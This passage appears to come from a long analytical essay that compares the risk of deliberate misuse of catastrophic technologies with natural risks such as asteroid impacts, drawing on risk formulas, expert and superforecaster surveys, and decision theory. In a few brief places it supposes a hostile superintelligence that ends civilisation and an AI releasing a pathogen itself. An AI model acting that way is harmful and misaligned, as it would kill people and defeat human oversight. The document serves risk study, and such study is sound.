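The last column gives the wait under the rule of three, which is 3 ÷ *EP* years. Adding holders doesn't shorten the wait, because the record grows faster but each holder must also meet a stricter limit. Even the shortest wait is about five times as long as modern humans have existed. The nuclear record gives an upper limit of 0.6% a year for each state, which is about 27,000 times too high to show that misuse is rarer than impacts in an average century and about 640,000 times too high for the coming century.

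A larger reference class doesn't solve the problem. Airline pilots have accumulated about 9 million pilot-years of opportunity since 1980, more than any other group considered so far. Even if none of them had crashed on purpose, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 3 million per pilot per year, which is above all three limits.

None of this shows that misuse is the larger danger, but the record alone cannot justify confidence that misuse is rarer than asteroid impacts. That confidence requires another reason, such as a physical obstacle that makes the act nearly impossible.

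### When the number of holders becomes very large

In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Joshua Cooper, a mathematician at the University of South Carolina, had already made an extreme version of this argument. The Fermi paradox is that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, even though there seems to be nothing special about the Earth. Cooper suggests that any species able to build rockets also has the computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, that it does so almost at once, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

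In Sotos's formula, if *P*, each holder's yearly chance of misuse, stays fixed above zero, the chance of surviving a given period falls towards zero as *E*, the number of holders, grows without limit. If one person in a thousand could design such a pathogen, there would be 8 million holders today. A median survival time of 1,000 years would then require *P* to be below about 1 in 12 billion.

Cooper's explanation holds only if the same thing happens to every civilisation, however its members think and whatever defences they build. The lack of signs of other civilisations is poor evidence for it, since we would also see none if life hardly ever began. As an argument about humans, though, it depends only on the first step, in which the skill spreads faster than any means of controlling it.

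Large numbers make accidents dangerous too. Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have access to a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3% per decade.

If each of the 500 were ten times as careful, the chance that at least one of them makes such an error would still be 39%. The calculation is the same for errors as for misuse, but the remedies differ. Torres suggests that drugs or other treatments to make people more moral might reduce deliberate attacks, but sees no sign that kind people make fewer mistakes.

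### Where the assumptions break down

Sotos assumes that holders act independently. But leaders watch each other, and the same war or false alarm could push several of them to act in the same year. Suppose ten holders each have a 1% chance of acting in a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If they always act together, it is only 1%. So for a given *P*, a tendency to act together makes a catastrophe less frequent. But contact between holders can also change *P*. A second nuclear state may frighten the first into restraint or into striking early, and the formula doesn't account for either effect.

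If the number of holders stays at nine and each has an annual misuse rate of 1 in 4.5 million, the risk over a century is 1 in 5,000. If the number of holders instead doubled every ten years while the misuse rate stayed the same, there would be about 9,200 holders by the end of the century. The total risk would be about 3%, nearly 150 times higher, and most of it would fall in the last two decades. Later holders might also differ from the first ones, who would probably be heads of state or screened specialists. Someone who bought the equipment cheaply fifty years later would not have been screened.

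AI could increase *E* by giving more people the necessary skills, but it could also raise the risk in other ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of computer attacks, each with separate estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts they make, the chance of success and the damage done. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimates are tentative, but researchers can check some of them because computer crime is common, unlike attacks that could kill a billion people.

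**Certain success.** Sotos's scientists and billionaires would have to build a weapon before they could use it. His *P* therefore combines the chance of trying with the chance of succeeding. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates them:

risk = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For biological attacks, the paper gives no figures for the number of attempts or the harm. But separating attempts from successes matters for the asteroid comparison. If every attempt succeeded, nine people would be as dangerous as asteroids in an average century if each tried once in 4.5 million years. If only 1 attempt in 100 succeeded, they would reach that level of danger if each tried once in 45,000 years.

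*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also argues that a lot of help with the informational stages may barely raise the chance of success while the physical stages stay very hard. One attacker's chance does stay low, but it rises by the same factor as the chance of completing the stage that became easier, whichever stage that is. If the chance of completing the informational stage rises from 10% to 90% and the chance for the physical stage stays at 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. That hardly matters with three people trying, but with 10,000 the expected number of successes rises from one to nine. The paper also warns that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones.

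Sotos accepts that the danger depends on the gap between attack and defence, but gives several reasons to expect attackers to stay ahead. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has a countermeasure. A treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Defenders must prepare for every kind of attack that an attacker might choose. Medical progress can also help attackers, because doctors are looking for ways to get the viruses that deliver gene therapy past the immune system.

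These are good reasons to doubt that a vaccine would arrive in time, but weaker reasons to think that nothing would work. Sotos says that keeping apart was a powerful defence against covid-19 when people did it. Doing so requires no knowledge of the particular microbe. In the formula, a defence that stopped 99 attacks in 100 would multiply the median survival time by 100, from 4 years to nearly 400. It is harder to know whether the defence would also stop the hundredth attacker, who might have chosen a pathogen that could get past it.

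Publication counts are an imperfect measure of capability. Someone can publish five papers using standard genetic methods without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous. The counts also miss people who don't publish, including scientists in secret weapons programmes. Sotos acknowledges that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition.

The case for counting billionaires is even weaker. It draws on the opinion of a molecular geneticist Sotos knew in 2014, who thought $1 billion would let someone with similar training kill 95% of humanity. By some estimates Aum Shinrikyo had more than $1 billion, and its biological weapons still failed, although biotechnology has improved a lot since the 1990s.

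### What happens when holders differ

Holders are unlikely to be equally dangerous. When Sotos introduced the formula, he remarked that any spread in *P* shortens survival. This is true of known differences between holders, but not of uncertainty about *P*.

When holders differ in known ways, the chance of a year without misuse is the product (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃) and so on. The product of several positive numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). So for a given average *P*, any difference between holders reduces the product and shortens survival.

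Differences between holders usually have little effect. If ten holders each have a misuse rate of 1% a year, the chance of a year without misuse is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, and the median survival time is 6.9 years. If nine of them would never act and the tenth has a rate of 10%, the average is the same, but the chance of a year without misuse is 90.0% and the median is 6.6 years. In a later appendix, Sotos shows that as long as nobody's *P* is above about 10%, the sum of the individual rates is almost all that matters, so someone three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three people.

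Uncertainty works the other way. Suppose ten holders all have the same misuse rate, but nobody knows whether it is 1 in 10,000 a year or 19 in 10,000, and each seems equally likely. The average is 1 in 1,000. Over a century, the chances of survival are:

- if the rate is certainly 1 in 1,000: 0.999^1,000 = 37%
- if it is 1 in 10,000: 0.9999^1,000 = 90%
- if it is 19 in 10,000: 0.9981^1,000 = 15%

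The average of the last two is 53%, well above 37%, and the median survival time rises from 69 years to about 116. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. As *P* rises, survival falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the low rate adds more to average survival than the high rate takes away.

Engineers see the same pattern when they test a batch of good and bad parts. The bad parts fail early, so the failure rate of those still working falls over time. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites the general result that when a population mixes two constant failure rates, its overall rate declines towards the lower one. In the ten-holder example, a century without misuse would make the lower rate about six times as probable as the higher one. The estimated danger from all ten would fall from 1% to about 0.35% a year, even though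 none of the holders had changed.

A wider range of possible rates has a larger effect. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a paper on machine learning, repeats a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. If the yearly risk is unknown, with an average of *k* and with higher values exponentially less likely, the chance of surviving *t* years is

1 ÷ (1 + *kt*), instead of e^(−*kt*).

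When the risk is uncertain in this way and averages 1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 9%. If the risk were known to be exactly 1% a year, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

Uncertainty about the rate noticeably lowers the chance of a catastrophe only over periods long enough for the risk to add up. In the first year, that chance depends almost entirely on the average rate, however uncertain the rate is. The same is true over a century when the risk is as low as that from asteroids, so the uncertainty does not relax the limits in the table above.

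Uncertainty about the misuse rate can also raise the average. Suppose someone is 99% sure that each of nine leaders has a misuse rate of 1 in 100 million, but gives a 1% credence to a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from the 1% credence, and the nine leaders together are about 45 times as dangerous as asteroids in an average century. To bring the average down to 1 in 4.5 million, where the nine leaders together would match the asteroid risk, that person would need a credence in the higher rate below about 1 in 4,700.

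### How many people, and what kind

Torres argues that researchers have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to who might use them. Most people would rather live in a world of pacifists where almost everyone can reach a weapon that would destroy it than in a world of psychopaths where only a quarter of the people can. Under the formula, a world with four times as many holders is safer only if each holder is less than a quarter as likely to act.

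One very dangerous holder can add more risk than thousands of ordinary ones. If each of Sotos's 2,755 billionaires has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in any year, the median time until one of them acts is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% chance, the median falls to 4.2 years, because that person adds more than fifty times as much risk as all the others together. Dividing the same total risk equally among all 2,755 would give 4.5 years, so almost none of the drop comes from the spread in *P*.

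Each new holder adds the same yearly risk as the last, which undermines a conclusion Sotos draws about AI. He calculates that adding one more person to 3,000 who could end civilisation shortens its median survival time by only 28 days, and adding one to 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. He infers that a hostile superintelligence would make little difference in a world with many dangerous people. But these reductions look small only because the median is already short. He also considers an AI with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, equivalent to about 50,000 of these people. Adding that AI to the 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13.

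The number of holders still matters even if nearly all of them are harmless, because each new one might be the exception. Turnover adds to that number. Heads of state have historically spent an average of a little over four years in power, so nine posts would have about 216 occupants in a century. Suppose that 1 leader in 10,000 had the 15% yearly rate that Sotos gave his billionaire, and that the rest would never act. Such a leader would have about an even chance of acting during an average spell in power. The risk over the century would then be about 1%, some fifty times the risk of an asteroid impact in an average century. Reducing it to the asteroid level of 1 in 5,000 would require that no more than about 1 leader in 530,000 be of this kind. The historical data cover only 3,025 spells in power, too few to establish a rate that low.

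## What experts and forecasters estimate

No record is long enough to show how often people with a planetary-scale technology would misuse it, so several organisations have asked specialists and skilled forecasters how likely various catastrophes are. The respondents rated human-caused catastrophes as far more likely than asteroid or volcanic ones. But hardly any of the questions were about one person killing deliberately, so testing Sagan and Ostro's argument against these estimates requires guessing how much of each one comes from such people.

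### Ord's estimates for the next hundred years

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He put the chance over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. His total is 1 in 6 for human-caused risks and 1 in 10,000 for natural risks, not counting natural pandemics, so the human-caused risk is about 1,700 times as large.

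Ord says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can be that precise, since even the number of zeros may be in doubt. It also notes that Ord mentions the "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" as a separate threat, but his table has no row for it. Either the table leaves such misuse out, or the 1 in 10 for AI includes an unknown amount of it.

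The figure for engineered pandemics has a similar problem. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that one of the sources of risk that worried him most was well-intentioned research that makes pathogens deadlier or more transmissible. He also expects language models to increase the risk of terrorism by enabling more people to make biological weapons, which would raise *E* even if *P* stayed the same.

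### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to make and score predictions, ran this tournament (the XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests about near-term events, and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, with prizes for well-argued explanations.

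An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people, roughly half of Sagan and Ostro's 1.5 billion. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI and 0.8% from engineered pathogens. The median estimate was 1% for natural pathogens and 0.05% for other natural causes.

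The three human-caused risks add up to about 6.9%, which is seven times the total for natural risks if pathogens are included and 140 times if they are not.

The estimate for natural disease is largely a judgement. Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how the teams reached a related forecast, the chance that a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, mainly because they expected modern medicine to keep the death toll down. Forecasters have no catalogue to check this sixfold reduction against, as astronomers do for asteroids.

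*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

### Why RAND avoided probabilities

A 2022 US law required the government to assess six kinds of global catastrophic risk, and RAND did the work. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) give frequencies for the natural hazards. An asteroid about 3 kilometres wide hits about once every 10 million years, and a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, though that class includes eruptions much smaller than Toba's. They report that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from "negligible to greater than 80%". They give no figure for AI, and find little evidence for estimating the chance of a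 deliberately engineered pandemic.

They had two reasons for not making probabilities the centre of the assessment. They would have had little confidence in any estimate for new or poorly understood risks, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that the six risks arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* also avoids making a new estimate, and instead reviews what scholars and statesmen have said about the likelihood of nuclear war.

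This caution is understandable, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on each danger. If its officials never write down a probability, they will probably act on an unstated one that nobody else can criticise.

### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed survey on biological risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

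| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' inner workings private and block attempts to get around the models' refusals. The law would also require companies that make custom DNA to screen customers and orders.

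Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's estimate for 2028 is 1.5%, five times the baseline. But the experts may have assumed that an AI this good at answering questions would also greatly help with laboratory work, and the largest laboratory trial since then found no clear benefit for beginners.

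If these rates lasted a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 26% at 0.3% a year and 78% at 1.5% a year. However, 100,000 deaths is one fifteen-thousandth of the death toll in Sagan and Ostro's global catastrophe, and "human-caused" covers much more than misuse.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public about larger disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers its survey from May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert estimates a 2% chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100. If AI instead matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, that estimate rises to 10%, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 15%. The published summary does not separate natural causes from the rest of that 15%.

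The survey also asked about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often, about as often as transport accidents. This is some evidence that they don't see misuse as the main danger at this scale, but events that kill a billion people may have very different causes.

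### A direct estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, comes much closer to the question Sagan and Ostro raised. He estimates a 0.15% chance a year that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, his estimate would rise to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

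Righetti's model is a more detailed version of *E* × *P*. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that they succeed. He expects an average of 2,000 deaths a year at the baseline. At a 0.15% chance a year, that implies about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, around a thousandth of Sagan and Ostro's 1.5 billion deaths. Even 10 million deaths, the top of his 90% range for a single epidemic, would be less than a hundredth of their figure. The 0.15% therefore can't be compared directly with the chance of an impact by a kilometre-size asteroid.

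### How much of the risk belongs to one person

The 2022 tournament had separate questions about biological attacks by states and by "non-state actors", which included any individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government. Aum Shinrikyo and a lone microbiologist would therefore both count as non-state actors. Superforecasters expected 0.038 non-state attacks and 0.15 state attacks by 2050, counting only attacks that killed at least 100,000 people. A dictator who ordered such an attack would be the kind of person Sagan feared, but his attack would be counted with those of any other government.

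The participants also reasoned mostly about attackers with ordinary aims. Many doubted that anyone would choose a biological weapon, because it is hard to aim and other weapons are easier to use. A few mentioned people who want to kill everyone.

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about nuclear terrorism and nuclear war separately. The median estimates of the chance of a million deaths by 2100 were 15% for terrorism and 30% for war. For a billion deaths, they were 1% and 10%, and for extinction, 0.03% and 1%. By these estimates, terrorists account for a smaller share of the risk as the death toll rises, so using their share of the risk from small attacks would overstate their part in a global catastrophe.

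This table shows how much the split matters, using the superforecasters' 0.8% estimate for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens. The shares are invented because nobody asked the forecasters to divide their estimate.

| Cause | Mostly accidents | Mixed | Mostly single actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| War between states | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Group | 9% | 20% | 20% |
| Single actor | 1% | 10% | 50% |
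| **Chance that a single actor causes a catastrophe by 2100** | **1 in 12,500** | **1 in 1,250** | **1 in 250** |

The same forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes apart from disease at 1 in 2,000. Misuse by one person is about a sixth as likely as such a catastrophe in the first column and eight times as likely in the last. The two are equally likely if single actors account for 1 in 16 of the catastrophes. In every column, misuse is less likely than a natural pandemic of the same severity, but at least about twelve times as likely as an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide over the same period.

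The categories also overlap. If half of the wars in the middle column each came from one ruler's decision to cause mass death, the single actor's share would rise from 10% to 30%, and the chance from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 420.

### Estimates for asteroids

Ord considered the deflection dilemma in *The Precipice* and wrote that a self-inflicted impact is "extremely unlikely, yet may still be the bigger risk". He gave no number for this risk, but his figure for natural impacts is 1 in a million per century, so a deliberate impact could be several times more likely and still be extremely unlikely.

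He also suggested that nuclear explosives might be the safest way to deflect an asteroid, because they can knock it off course but aren't precise enough to aim it at a particular country. That imprecision would deter a government trying to win a war, but not someone who wanted a global catastrophe.

The only worked estimates for asteroid misuse seem to come from an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, around the time of NASA's DART test in September 2022. One participant multiplied seven guesses about the next 50 years, and another replied that two of them were much too high.

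| Condition | Original guess | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to destroy the Earth indiscriminately | About 1 | |
| They are able to deflect asteroids | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It is their easiest method of mass destruction | 1 in 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A suitable asteroid passes close enough | 1 in 20 | |
| Nobody discovers and stops the plan before launch | 1 in 50 | |
| They steer the asteroid accurately enough to hit | 1 in 8 | |
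| Nobody deflects it away again | 1 in 10 | |
| **All seven** | **1 in 5.6 million** | **1 in 80 billion** |

(The bottom figure in the last column uses the original guesses where the reply gave none.)

The first participant put the chance that deflection technology would save the Earth from an undiscovered asteroid at 1 in 4 billion, about 700 times lower than the chance of misuse. Lowering the second guess from 10% to 1 in 1,000 cuts the chance of misuse to 1 in 560 million, which is still seven times the chance that the technology would save the Earth. With both changes, misuse becomes 20 times less likely than saving the Earth.

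The reply's estimate of 1 in 1,000 was based on DART's cost of about $325 million and its team of hundreds of specialists. This is a sensible reason to doubt that a small group could do it, but a weaker one for doubting that a large state could within 50 years. The change to the third guess was based on an attacker who wanted to hit a city such as New York, so it has little bearing on a global catastrophe.

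Both participants said that their numbers were intuitive. The first number is the weakest, because it treats as certain what Sagan and Ostro most needed to show. The estimate of natural risk is also doubtful. It starts from a 1 in a billion chance that an undiscovered asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, whereas Ord's calculation from survey data implies about 1 in 240,000 over 50 years for asteroids 1 to 10 kilometres wide. Using Ord's figure would make the benefit larger than the original estimate of misuse, although a single spacecraft like DART could not deflect an asteroid of that size.

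### How far to trust these numbers

Forecasters agree fairly well about events that have happened several times. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people in the next ten years at between 10% and 30%, below the 33.5% implied by four such pandemics in the past century. Forecasters disagree much more about catastrophes without precedent. In the tournament, biorisk experts' estimates for engineered pathogens were about four times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and a hundred times theirs for extinction. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, for a somewhat broader outcome, is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

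These gaps remained large even though the tournament gave people months to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Working together hardly changed either group's view.

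Some answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median biorisk expert expected no biological attacks with 100,000 deaths before 2050, but gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to specific ways a catastrophe could happen, or may have had in mind ways the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly from people who already worked on existential risk.

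The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of about 5%. Others first saw examples of very rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, some 750,000 times lower. The chance of a kilometre-size asteroid impact this century lies between those two medians, so the way the question is asked could determine whether a survey's median for extinction falls above or below it. Experienced forecasters are more used to small numbers and may be less affected by the wording.

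Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly. The XPT therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to be less worried. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. But the scores may measure how well people know their colleagues. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they beat the experts only at predicting what superforecasters would say.

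The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares shorter-term forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. Individually, though, they did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it gives no reason to favor the higher or lower estimates.

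The superforecasters' largest errors were about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Since the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their estimates of AI risk may also be too low. The subgroup who answered a follow-up survey raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI arrives by 2070.

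Righetti recounts that in a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No attack on the scale they feared followed, although insurgents in Iraq did add chlorine to truck bombs. One outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but this one fits a pattern of overestimating the threat. After the Tokyo attack, many officials expected a wave of similar attacks that never came.

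In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that many high estimates have little evidence behind them and look weaker the more closely one examines them. For example, he finds little in climate science to support Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. On engineered pandemics, he objects that people who give high figures rarely explain in detail how a pathogen could kill everyone, which many specialists doubt is possible.

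Biosecurity researchers reply that publishing the details would help attackers. This is a real constraint, but it prevents outsiders from checking the numbers, so it isn't a reason to believe them. Another reply is that very low estimates also need evidence, so the lack of a proven route to extinction doesn't justify a tiny probability. Ord has since concluded that climate change poses less risk than he thought, because the most extreme warming now looks less likely, but that the risk from nuclear war has risen.

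Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to distrust the size of these estimates. But even if Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 30 times his figure for asteroid impacts. The criticism is a much stronger objection to claims about single actors, who may account for only a small part of the 1 in 30.

### Human-caused and natural risks, as the same people see them

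Each row gives estimates from one person or group, so the comparison within a row isn't distorted by some forecasters being more pessimistic than others. Human-caused risk is higher in every row, though only slightly for diseases that kill 1% of humanity. None of the human-caused figures separates misuse by one person from accidents, wars and attacks by groups.

| Who | Event | Human-caused | Natural |
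|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,000, plus 1 in 10,000 from pandemics |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents, 2008 | Extinction through a pandemic by 2100 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Nuclear 4%, AI 2.13%, pathogens 0.8% | Pathogens 1%, other causes 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear 0.074%, pathogens 0.01% | Pathogens 0.0018%, other causes 0.0043% |
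| Superforecasters, 2022 | A pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 3.63% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | A pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10.25% | 8.14% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | A pathogen kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 3% | 0.85% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | Extinction through a pathogen by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |

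## Whether the two probabilities belong on one scale

The forecasters compared a misuse estimate with an asteroid impact rate, which assumes that the two numbers mean roughly the same thing. Some philosophers and risk analysts reject that assumption. Much of their case comes from counterterrorism, where the US government has assessed the risk from attackers with methods that engineers designed for reactor accidents.

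### A counted rate and a degree of belief

The most obvious objection is that the impact rate is a counted frequency, while any figure for misuse is a credence.

The figure of 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid impact in the coming century is also a credence, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. But another team can check that figure by searching the sky again, and there is no similar way to check an estimate of how often ten rulers would misuse a weapon that none of them has.

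People often compare human and natural hazards when both have victims to count. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* quotes a calculation that Americans are twice as likely to die in a natural disaster as to be killed by a terrorist. By the same calculation, terrorists in the United States and Canada would have to kill 35 times as many people before the yearly risk reached 1 in 100,000, about where risk experts start to call a hazard unacceptable. *Hardly Existential* (2010) makes a similar comparison with other dangers. These averages describe past attacks, and a single attack that killed a billion people would make them irrelevant.

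Decision theorists reply that a government can't avoid ranking the two risks. A minister might have to decide whether to build a system that would certainly stop any asteroid but might be misused. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and cost doesn't matter, building makes sense only if the chance of misuse this century is below 1 in 120,000. Whichever she chooses, she acts as if she had judged whether the chance is below that figure.

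*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI risk, argues that there is no alternative to using rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who opposed the launch had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to launch or wait.

An analyst can put a number on the minister's judgment by asking her to choose between the misuse risk and a draw from an urn in which one ball in *N* is black, where drawing a black ball means the same catastrophe. If she is indifferent when *N* is 50,000, her estimate of the probability of misuse is 1 in 50,000.

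In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that counts against this method. He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds or measure them from similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to measure. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the difference affects how people bet. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both make up less than half of the balls in the unknown urn.

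Defenders of imprecise probability therefore describe a person's opinion with a set of probabilities. The minister may think that any probability of misuse from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 fits the evidence. She might then have no preference between the risk of misuse and the risk of drawing the one black ball from an urn of 100,000. She might still have none if someone added 100,000 white balls, which would halve the urn's risk. If she had thought the two risks equally bad, that change would have made her prefer the urn.

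If she holds a range of probabilities instead of a single one, her choice no longer shows which event she thinks is likelier. Suppose she compares the highest chance of catastrophe under each option and picks the option where it is lower. That chance is 1 in 120,000 if she waits and 1 in 1,000 if she builds, so she waits, without believing that misuse is likelier than an impact. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recommend a rule of this kind for defending against terrorists. The drawback is that her choice depends on the top of the range, which may be the number she knows least about. If she lowered it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200,000, she would build under the same rule.

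The defenders of imprecision seem right that a choice needn't express a ranking, but they haven't shown that comparison is impossible. If every probability in the minister's set were above the asteroid figure, misuse would be the larger risk whichever was correct. But in practice the sets can be extremely wide. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by a factor of up to a billion.

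### Attackers who adapt

An asteroid doesn't change course because someone has built a telescope. Attackers study defences and choose when and where to strike. After 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security had to compare many kinds of attack, and the national laboratories proposed the method used for nuclear reactors. Its usual form for terrorism is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

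where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds if someone tries it, and consequence is the harm.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula leaves out correlations between its three factors. If a building has guards on half of all days, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time when they are there and 90% when they aren't, average vulnerability is 50%. If someone attacks on half of all days, the formula gives a successful attack on 25% of days. That is correct for an attacker who picks days at random, but an attacker who watches the building and comes only when the guards are away succeeds on 45% of days.

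The same error could affect *E* × *P* if analysts estimated attempts and success separately. A ruler might wait until the crew was loyal and other countries had let their defences weaken. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker makes fewer attempts but is more likely to succeed in each, so an average chance of success means little unless the analyst knows how long the attacker will wait.

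The best-known dispute about the method concerns the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the department had modelled terrorists' behaviour. An interim report had been milder, but a draft of the review advised against basing decisions on the assessment. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) responded to that draft.

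One alternative the National Academies describe is a red team, a group of people who play the terrorists, sometimes against others who play the defenders. The players have to immerse themselves in the enemy's culture, tactics and beliefs. This is feasible for an organisation like al-Qaeda but much harder for someone who wants everybody dead, because so few cases are known.

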